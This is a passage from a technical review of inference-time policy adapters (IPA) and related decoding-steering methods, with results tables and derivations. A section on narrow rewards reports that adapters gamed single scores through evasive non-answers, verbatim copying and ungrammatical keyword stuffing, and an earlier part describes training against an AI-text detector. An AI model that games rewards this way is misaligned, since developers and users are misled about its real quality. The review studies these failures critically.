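The third task was to continue news articles from the XSum dataset in text that reads as if a person had written it. The model received the first 32 words of an article and wrote the next 84 tokens. The reward multiplied three scores: diversity (few repeated phrases), coherence with the opening, and an AI-text detector's estimate of the probability that a person wrote the text. The main metric outside the reward was MAUVE, which measures how closely the distribution of generated texts matches that of human texts.

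| System | Coherence | Detector: "human" | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, nucleus sampling | 47.6 | 13.2 | 56.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, typical sampling | 46.1 | 23.5 | 63.9 |
| GPT-2 XL, contrastive decoding | 49.4 | 36.7 | 62.0 |
| GPT-2 XL with IPA | 51.8 | 50.9 | 84.2 |
| GPT-3, nucleus sampling | 56.2 | 18.6 | 63.7 |
| GPT-3 with IPA⁻ | 57.3 | 22.6 | 71.4 |
| GPT-3 with IPA* | 61.9 | 32.8 | 73.2 |

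Typical sampling and contrastive decoding are generation rules designed to make text more natural without training. IPA beat the better of them by 20 points on MAUVE. In pairwise comparisons on 100 articles, human raters chose IPA's text an average of 1.8 times as often as the alternatives. In this experiment, IPA did better on these independent checks as well as on the reward.

However, MAUVE measures how close a text is to human writing, which is different from ranking writing ability. It puts plain GPT-3 level with GPT-2 XL under typical sampling, and GPT-2 XL with IPA well above GPT-3 with IPA. The detector used in the reward measures something similar, and most of the gain in MAUVE came from training against it. When Lu and colleagues rewarded GPT-2 XL's adapter for coherence alone, MAUVE reached 68.3. Adding the detector to the reward raised it to 84.3, and adding diversity left it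 almost unchanged at 84.2.

That detector performed poorly. The footnote in the IPA paper links to promptslab's *Openai Detector*, a small package that passes text to OpenAI's web classifier. OpenAI reported in *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) that the classifier caught 26 percent of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human-written ones. It was "very unreliable" on texts below 1,000 characters, and 84 tokens of English come to fewer than 400 characters.

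A poor detector can still be a useful reward. OpenAI set a high threshold for the detector's verdict to avoid false accusations, and the underlying score may separate texts better than the verdict does. Training also averages over thousands of samples, so random errors partly cancel. The MAUVE scores and human ratings suggest that the detector was a useful reward here, while the detector's own column in the results is weak evidence.

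### Dialogue

The dialogue tasks used Blenderbot, a family of chatbots from Meta. DiaSafety contains 54,000 examples of chatbot replies that are unsafe in context, such as agreeing with a user's abusive remark. Lu and colleagues trained a classifier on its safe and unsafe replies and used it in both the reward and the evaluation. With IPA, Blenderbot's score from this classifier rose from 0.53 to 0.78, above ChatGPT's 0.74. Human raters judged 200 examples on a three-point scale and saw a smaller improvement in safety, from 1.43 to 1.57. They rated ChatGPT slightly higher, at 1.60.

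Raters found IPA's replies more coherent than ChatGPT's, 2.75 to 2.68, but the instructions influenced that result. Raters were told that a reply is incoherent if it is too generic, and one of the examples was "I am a language model, I do not have feelings". ChatGPT often answered unsafe remarks this way. It is fair to dislike such replies, but raters were instructed to mark them down.

In the last task, the model received a passage of facts and a conversation, and had to reply without adding anything the passage didn't support. A critic model scored faithfulness, again for both the reward and the evaluation. IPA raised Blenderbot's score from 10.3 to 76.6, while the best model fine-tuned for the task reached 58.6. Many of the conversations used to fine-tune the competing models contained invented facts, which lowered their scores.

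This experiment provides the weakest evidence of the five. No human raters judged the replies, and the two measures that weren't part of the reward both compare the reply with the source passage, so copying raises both. Word overlap (an F1 score, where 100 is a perfect match) rose from 9.8 to 80.1. Replies that share so many words with the source are faithful to it, but they may do little more than repeat it.

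### Gaming a narrow reward

Lu and colleagues also trained adapters on a single score for four of the tasks. In each pair of numbers below, the first comes from the single reward and the second from the full reward used in the main experiments:

| Task | Single reward | Its own score | Other scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | Coverage | 90.8 / 88.5 | Fluency 83.9 / 92.6 |
| News | Coherence | 65.0 / 51.8 | Detector 5.4 / 50.9 |
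| Safe dialogue | Safety | 0.85 / 0.78 | Coherence 0.82 / 0.90, engagingness 1.32 / 1.91 |
| Factual dialogue | Faithfulness | 85.3 / 76.6 | Coherence 0.84 / 0.91, engagingness 1.01 / 1.34 |

Each narrow reward raised the score it targeted but made the text worse by some other measure. The adapter rewarded only for safety learned to give evasive replies such as "I don't know..." and "I'm not sure...". The one rewarded only for faithfulness often copied the given passage word for word. The one rewarded only for coverage included the keywords but wrote sentences that were less grammatical. Researchers call this reward gaming, which means satisfying the scoring rule in a way the system's designers didn't want.

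Multiplying several scores makes such shortcuts less rewarding, because a near-zero score on any one of them lowers the whole product. This only guards against failures that the designers noticed and could score. Part of the recovery in the table follows automatically from adding coherence and engagingness to the reward, and in the dialogue tasks the same grading model, UniEval, scored them in both training and testing.

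The toxicity adapter trained only on Perspective API's score, which has failures that a product of this kind would not catch. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the API rated "I am a gay man" as toxic merely because it named an identity. Hartmann and colleagues also cite studies in which the API flagged African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often. Training on these scores rewards an adapter for avoiding such language altogether, and evaluation with the same API would count the avoidance as success. The IPA paper doesn't measure whether this happened.

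Lu and colleagues concede that any bias in the API will carry over into what IPA learns, and they expect IPA to benefit as more accurate and inclusive classifiers appear. This is a reasonable response to the complaint about bias, although each better classifier would require training a new adapter. It doesn't address the problem in the ablations, where faithfulness was a sensible thing to measure and the adapter still learned to copy. They also acknowledge that IPA needs the base model's logits and that some goals are hard to express as a reward. They note that someone could train an adapter to produce hate speech or misinformation, but see little added risk because existing techniques already allow it.

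### Whether the experiments can be repeated

OpenAI has shut down text-davinci-003, so nobody outside the company can repeat the GPT-3 experiments. OpenAI scheduled its recommended replacement, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, to close on September 28, 2026. It also closed the March 2023 version of GPT-4 in March 2026 and scheduled the June 2023 version to close in October.

OpenAI withdrew the AI-text classifier on July 20, 2023, because of its low accuracy, several months before the IPA paper appeared at EMNLP. The news experiment has thus lost its reward as well as one of its measures. (OpenAI had released an older detector too, and the team may have used that one for the many texts that training requires, but the paper's footnote points to the newer classifier.)

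Perspective API will also shut down, with December 31, 2026 given as the last day of service in Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February. Users who still have access would get scores from the current model, not the version used to evaluate IPA in 2023. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which will help in comparing other classifiers with Perspective but can't be used to score newly generated continuations. Detoxify, the most common open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and shares its notion of toxicity.

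The other models, GPT-2, Blenderbot and LLaMA, can all be downloaded. The most practical experiment to repeat is the keyword task with LLaMA, because a few lines of code can compute coverage and CoLA is public. This experiment would also be a good one for adding the missing controls: the adapter by itself, an untrained adapter, and an adapter with far fewer than 7 billion parameters.

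## How IPA relates to Controlled Decoding, proxy-tuning and later methods

The exact solution of KL-penalised reinforcement learning, $\pi^*$, multiplies the base model's probability for a whole text by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the result. Working out what this implies for a single token gives the distribution an ideal adapter would have. It also makes IPA easier to compare with other methods, because most of them multiply the base model's probabilities by a similar factor but learn it in different ways.

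### What an ideal adapter would compute

To get from whole responses to tokens, take the text so far plus one candidate for the next token, and call this $y_{\le t}$. Add up $\pi^*$ over all the responses that begin this way. Apart from the rescaling constant, the total is the base model's probability for $y_{\le t}$ times the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the ways the base model might finish the text. That average defines a value for the text so far:

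$$V(y_{\le t}) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{rest} \sim p_{\text{base}}}\!\left[e^{r/\beta} \mid y_{\le t}\right]$$

Dividing this total by the total for the text without the candidate gives the candidate's probability:

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = p_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})\;\frac{e^{V(y_{\le t})/\beta}}{e^{V(y_{<t})/\beta}}$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so rescaling cancels it. The ideal adapter is therefore proportional to $e^{V(y_{\le t})/\beta}$, where *V* is called a soft value in reinforcement learning. An adapter large enough to represent this function would make the token-by-token product equal to the optimum for whole texts, even though IPA fixes both exponents at one.

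In practice *V* has to be learned, because it averages over every possible continuation. The adapters that Lu and colleagues trained are not guaranteed to converge to it, because the formula gives the target of standard KL-penalised training, and their algorithm, Quark, has a related but different target. Quark uses the ranking of rewards instead of their size, and its penalty takes the KL divergence in the opposite direction.

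### Controlled Decoding predicts the reward

In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) train a separate model to predict *V*, the plain average of the reward that a partial text will eventually earn if the base model completes it. Their method, Controlled Decoding (CD), multiplies the base model's probability for each token by $e^{\lambda V}$, where λ sets the strength. They prove that this rule is optimal for a trade-off between reward and KL divergence at each token, and note that this trade-off is more restrictive than the one for whole responses.

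For example, suppose the base model gives two tokens equal probability. Half of its continuations after the first token earn a reward of 1 and half earn 0, while all of its continuations after the second earn 0.6. The second token therefore has the higher average reward, 0.6 to 0.5. But with β = 0.25, the first token has a soft value of 0.83 and is chosen 72 percent of the time under the whole-text optimum. Under CD's rule with the matching strength, λ = 4, it is chosen 40 percent of the time. CD's value for the first token is its average reward when the base model finishes the text unsteered. The soft value is higher because it accounts for steering at later tokens, which can still avoid the continuations that earn 0.

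Controlled Decoding (CD) has two ways to train its predictor. The first, taken from an earlier method called FUDGE, samples responses from the base model and trains the predictor to estimate each response's final reward from every point in it. The second, CD-Q, moves each estimate towards the average of the predictor's own estimates one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. CD-Q can train on existing responses.

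The predictor can then steer each token or choose between longer pieces of text. In the second, blockwise version, the base model writes *K* continuations of, say, 32 tokens, CD keeps the one with the highest predicted reward, and the process repeats from there. Unlike IPA, blockwise CD needs only sampled text during generation, so it could steer a model whose interface hides the probabilities, provided the interface can continue a partial answer.

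In the main experiment, Mudgal and colleagues rewarded a small Google model, PaLM 2-XXS, for writing long replies to Reddit conversations. Length is a poor measure of quality, but it can be measured exactly, so there were no scoring errors for the predictor to exploit. Blockwise CD-Q with *K* = 6 reached about the same length and KL divergence as the best of 50 complete responses. It also made a better trade-off between the two than PPO or direct preference optimization (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

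The results were weaker when the reward was a model of helpfulness and harmlessness. Steering each token offered little improvement over fine-tuning. Blockwise CD did much better but didn't match choosing the best of *K* complete responses. The predictor's accuracy may be part of the reason, since it picked the answer people preferred in 63 percent of test pairs, compared with 71 percent for the reward model it was trained to predict.

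IPA has an advantage here because it trains on text that the combined models generate. If a mistake by the adapter lowers the reward, further training can correct it. CD's predictor learns from text that the base model generated without steering, and its training doesn't evaluate the steered text. CD is more flexible after training, though, because users can change λ or combine predictors without retraining. Mudgal and colleagues added a length penalty this way and kept replies from getting longer, with some loss of helpfulness. They also reused the PaLM 2-XXS predictors with two larger PaLM 2 models, where blockwise CD performed about as well as best-of-*K*.

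### GenARM uses nearly the same product

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, a paper for the 2025 ICLR conference, come closer to IPA's formula. Their guide is a complete language model, $\pi_r$, and its log-probability for a response serves as the reward. GenARM chooses tokens from

$$\tilde{\pi}(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \propto p_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})\; \pi_r(y_t \mid y_{<t})^{1/\beta},$$

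which is IPA's product when β = 1. The training is different. GenARM learns from pairs of responses in which people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, by minimising

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta_r \log \pi_r(y_w \mid x) - \beta_r \log \pi_r(y_l \mid x)\big),$$

where σ is the logistic function and $\beta_r$ a training setting. This raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one. It takes no reinforcement learning, and the base model plays no part in it. As with DExperts, someone must first turn a goal that exists only as a program into training data, here by pairing successes with failures.

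Xu and colleagues prove that a log-probability can serve as a general reward, even though log-probabilities can't be positive and their exponentials must sum to one. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the ranking of the responses nor the optimal policy. Subtracting $\log \sum_z e^{r(x,z)}$ from any reward *r* therefore gives a log-probability that leads to the same policy.

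The theorem is about whole responses, however, while GenARM, like IPA, rescales the product at every token. Under the whole-response product, the probability of the next token has an extra factor:

$$p_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})\;\pi_r(y_t \mid y_{<t})^{1/\beta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{rest} \sim p_{\text{base}}}\!\left[\pi_r(\text{rest} \mid y_{\le t})^{1/\beta}\right]$$

Suppose the base model nearly always follows a certain token with a sentence to which the guide assigns very low probability. The extra factor makes that token less likely before the sentence begins. GenARM's rule has no such factor, so it only acts once the sentence has begun, when the base model may offer few alternatives. IPA's adapter can learn to avoid that earlier token because it is trained inside the token-by-token product. Xu and colleagues cite a theory of how people form preferences under which GenARM's token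 scores already account for future reward, but real preference data may not fit that theory.

GenARM works well in practice. When it used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA as both base and guide, GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of a DPO-trained model in 48 percent of comparisons and preferred the DPO model's answers in 45 percent. Xu and colleagues then paired a 7-billion-parameter guide with the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 2. This combination recovered more than 70 percent of the improvement gained by DPO training of the large model, measured by win rate against the smallest Tulu 2. Measured by win rate against GPT-4, the share was about 50 percent, or just over 60 percent after a correction for answer length.

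The exponent 1/β can change after training, and each guide can have its own exponent when several are combined. Xu and colleagues trained one guide for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, then varied the balance between them during generation. This requires an extra model for each goal. *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) instead trains one guide that takes the desired balance as an input. It labels its training pairs with existing reward models, which shows how to turn a score into the data that GenARM needs.

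### An IPA adapter is the ratio that proxy-tuning computes

When Lu and colleagues steered GPT-3, they trained the adapter with a smaller approximate policy. Call the resulting small tailored policy *q*. Then

$$q \propto p_{\text{approx}}\, p_{\text{adapter}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_{\text{adapter}} \propto \frac{q}{p_{\text{approx}}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_{\text{tailored}} \propto p_{\text{base}}\,\frac{q}{p_{\text{approx}}}.$$

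This is the DExperts formula at a strength of one, with *q* as the expert and the approximate policy as the anti-expert. In the earlier three-token example, the approximate policy (0.20, 0.45, 0.35) and the adapter (0.05, 0.50, 0.45) produce a *q* of about (0.025, 0.573, 0.401). Dividing *q* by the approximate policy and rescaling gives back the adapter.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, apply the formula to general fine-tuning and call it proxy-tuning. The expert is a small model that someone has already tuned, and the anti-expert is its untuned version. (They describe IPA as adding "a head on top of the LM", but its adapter is a separate language model.)

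IPA learns the ratio in a single network, so it runs one small model beside the large one, while proxy-tuning runs two. But proxy-tuning can use any downloadable model that comes in tuned and untuned versions, without further training. If its expert and anti-expert are identical, they cancel and leave the base model's output distribution unchanged, whereas an untrained IPA adapter sharpens it.

In the main experiment, Liu and colleagues steered the untuned Llama 2 70B with the 7-billion-parameter chat model and its untuned version. For programming, they used a code-trained Llama 2 7B as the expert:

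| Test | 70B untuned | 7B expert alone | 70B with proxy-tuning | 70B tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (AlpacaFarm, % wins) | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K, %) | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| Toxic continuations (ToxiGen, %) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice (%) | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA, written answers (%) | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 |
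| Python functions (CodexEval, %) | 62.0 | 68.9 | 70.7 | 89.2 |
| Data-science code (DS-1000, %) | 43.9 | 53.6 | 50.6 | 67.6 |

Across the first five rows, proxy-tuning closed an average of 88 percent of the gap between the untuned and the directly tuned 70B model. That average makes proxy-tuning look better than it is, because the untuned model hardly follows instructions and the small expert alone closes most of the gap. On GSM8K, where the large model's ability matters more, proxy-tuning closed about 53 percent. On code, the combination barely beat the 7B expert on one test and did worse on the other, even though its base model has ten times as many parameters. These results make it more worrying that IPA's keyword experiment lacks a control testing *q* without GPT-3.

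Liu and colleagues also tested proxy-tuning on GPT-3.5, a closed model whose interface returned only the top five log-probabilities and couldn't continue a partial answer. They therefore limited the test to multiple-choice questions about recent news, which need only a single-letter answer. The expert was a Llama 2 7B trained on articles retrieved for those questions. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 54.2 to 56.5 percent, although the expert alone scored only 37.2 percent. So a weak model can correct a stronger one, but the test did not involve writing sentences.

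IPA and DExperts both multiply GPT-3's probabilities by a correction of the same form. Apart from the strength of the correction and the sharpening, IPA's lower toxicity scores must therefore come from how its small model was trained. In that training, IPA had the same advantage as Quark, because its reward was also the evaluation metric. The CD, GenARM and proxy-tuning experiments described here do not include IPA, and their tasks and base models differ too much from IPA's to support a ranking.

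### When a small model's correction suits a large one

The soft value depends on which model will finish the text. An adapter trained with a small stand-in learns which tokens lead to a high reward when the small model continues. For toxicity, the soft value is probably much the same for both models, because an insult lowers the score whichever model completes the sentence. It may differ for a hard mathematics problem. If the small model can't carry out a promising approach, the adapter will discourage that approach even in a large model that could carry it out.

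Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RAST*, tested this kind of transfer on mathematics. They applied the proxy-tuning formula to Qwen-2.5 models, with a small model before and after reinforcement learning as the pair. The table shows accuracy in percent on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and on AIME24, 30 harder ones:

| Guide for Qwen-2.5-32B | MATH500, guide alone | MATH500, guided 32B | AIME24, guide alone | AIME24, guided 32B |
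|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.6 | – | 3.3 |
| 1.5B | – | 73.7 | – | 12.5 |
| 7B | 76.3 | 79.0 | 15.6 | 16.4 |
| 14B | 78.2 | 80.7 | 14.4 | 18.3 |
| Direct reinforcement learning on the 32B model | – | 81.3 | – | 27.6 |

With the 14B guide, the large model almost matched direct training on MATH500 but fell well short on AIME24. This would be expected if the small model's correction is less suitable for problems it can't solve. The gain over the unguided model is less certain than it looks because Ouyang and colleagues always took the unguided model's most likely token, but averaged the other results over 32 sampled runs. The 1.5B guide was also at a disadvantage because its prompt differed from the one used in its training. Adding the large model to the 14B guide improved on the guide alone by only 2 to 4 points on MATH500 and AIME24, and the combination uses about 60 billion parameters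 for every token.

Ouyang and colleagues suggest why transfer works. They fed solutions by the RL-trained 32B model to the untrained version, one token at a time, and its first choice matched the next token 95 percent of the time. The tokens it missed were often words that begin a check or a new approach, such as "instead". A small model may be able to learn when to check its work even if it can't solve the problem. Transfer also worked better when the two models had learned similar corrections and when they were closer in size. Averaged over six mathematics tests, the 7B correction recovered 84 percent of the gain from direct training in the 14B model but 63 percent in the 32B model.

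Xiao, Koo and colleagues (2025), in *ProxyThinker*, found a similar pattern in models that answer questions about images. A small expert trained with reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 62.7 to 66.3 percent on a test of spatial perception. An expert trained on worked examples left it at 62.5 percent, even though that expert scored higher on its own. This is encouraging for IPA, whose adapters are trained with reinforcement learning, but it isn't a general rule, because Liu and colleagues successfully transferred corrections from models trained on examples. On MMMU, a test that relies more on factual knowledge, none of the reinforcement-trained experts helped the 32-billion-parameter model.

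### Robot control and learned sampling settings

*Proxy Policy Steering* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts proxy-tuning to robots. The base model, $\pi_{0.5}$, has about 3 billion parameters and generates a movement by refining random noise in steps. Ning and colleagues first train a 32-million-parameter network to imitate the base model on the task, much as IPA* begins by distilling GPT-3. They then train a copy of this network on 50 demonstrations. At every refinement step, they add 0.4 times the difference between the two networks' outputs to the base model's output.

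Average success over 12 tasks, such as folding jeans and loading a coffee machine, rose by 55 percentage points. Each method had only ten trials on each of the eight real-world tasks, and 100 on the four simulated ones. In simulation, success fell from 64 to 55 percent when Ning and colleagues subtracted the base model's output instead of the imitator's. The two small networks share many errors, which cancel in the subtraction, but the base model's errors are different. IPA gets a matched pair automatically because its implied expert *q* contains the approximate policy as a factor.

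*Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding* (Su, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a small network that sets the sampling temperature for each token, based on the frozen model's internal state and the number of tokens left. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this improved accuracy by up to 10.2 percent over the best fixed setting with the same token limit. In IPA's terms, sampling at temperature *T* multiplies the base distribution by an adapter proportional to $p_{\text{base}}^{1/T-1}$. This adapter can sharpen or flatten the distribution but can't change the model's ranking of tokens.

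*Test-Time Adaptive Decoding Policy via Learning for Self-Improving Generation* (Bhardwaj, Ong and colleagues, 2026) trains a similar network with PPO to set the temperature and nucleus-sampling threshold for summarization. On summaries of scientific papers, the network raised a 2-billion-parameter model's score from 0.275 at a fixed temperature to 0.353. That score was the training reward, which combined overlap with a reference summary, length, repetition and other features. When the reward was overlap alone, the learned policy scored 0.169 and the fixed temperature scored 0.170.
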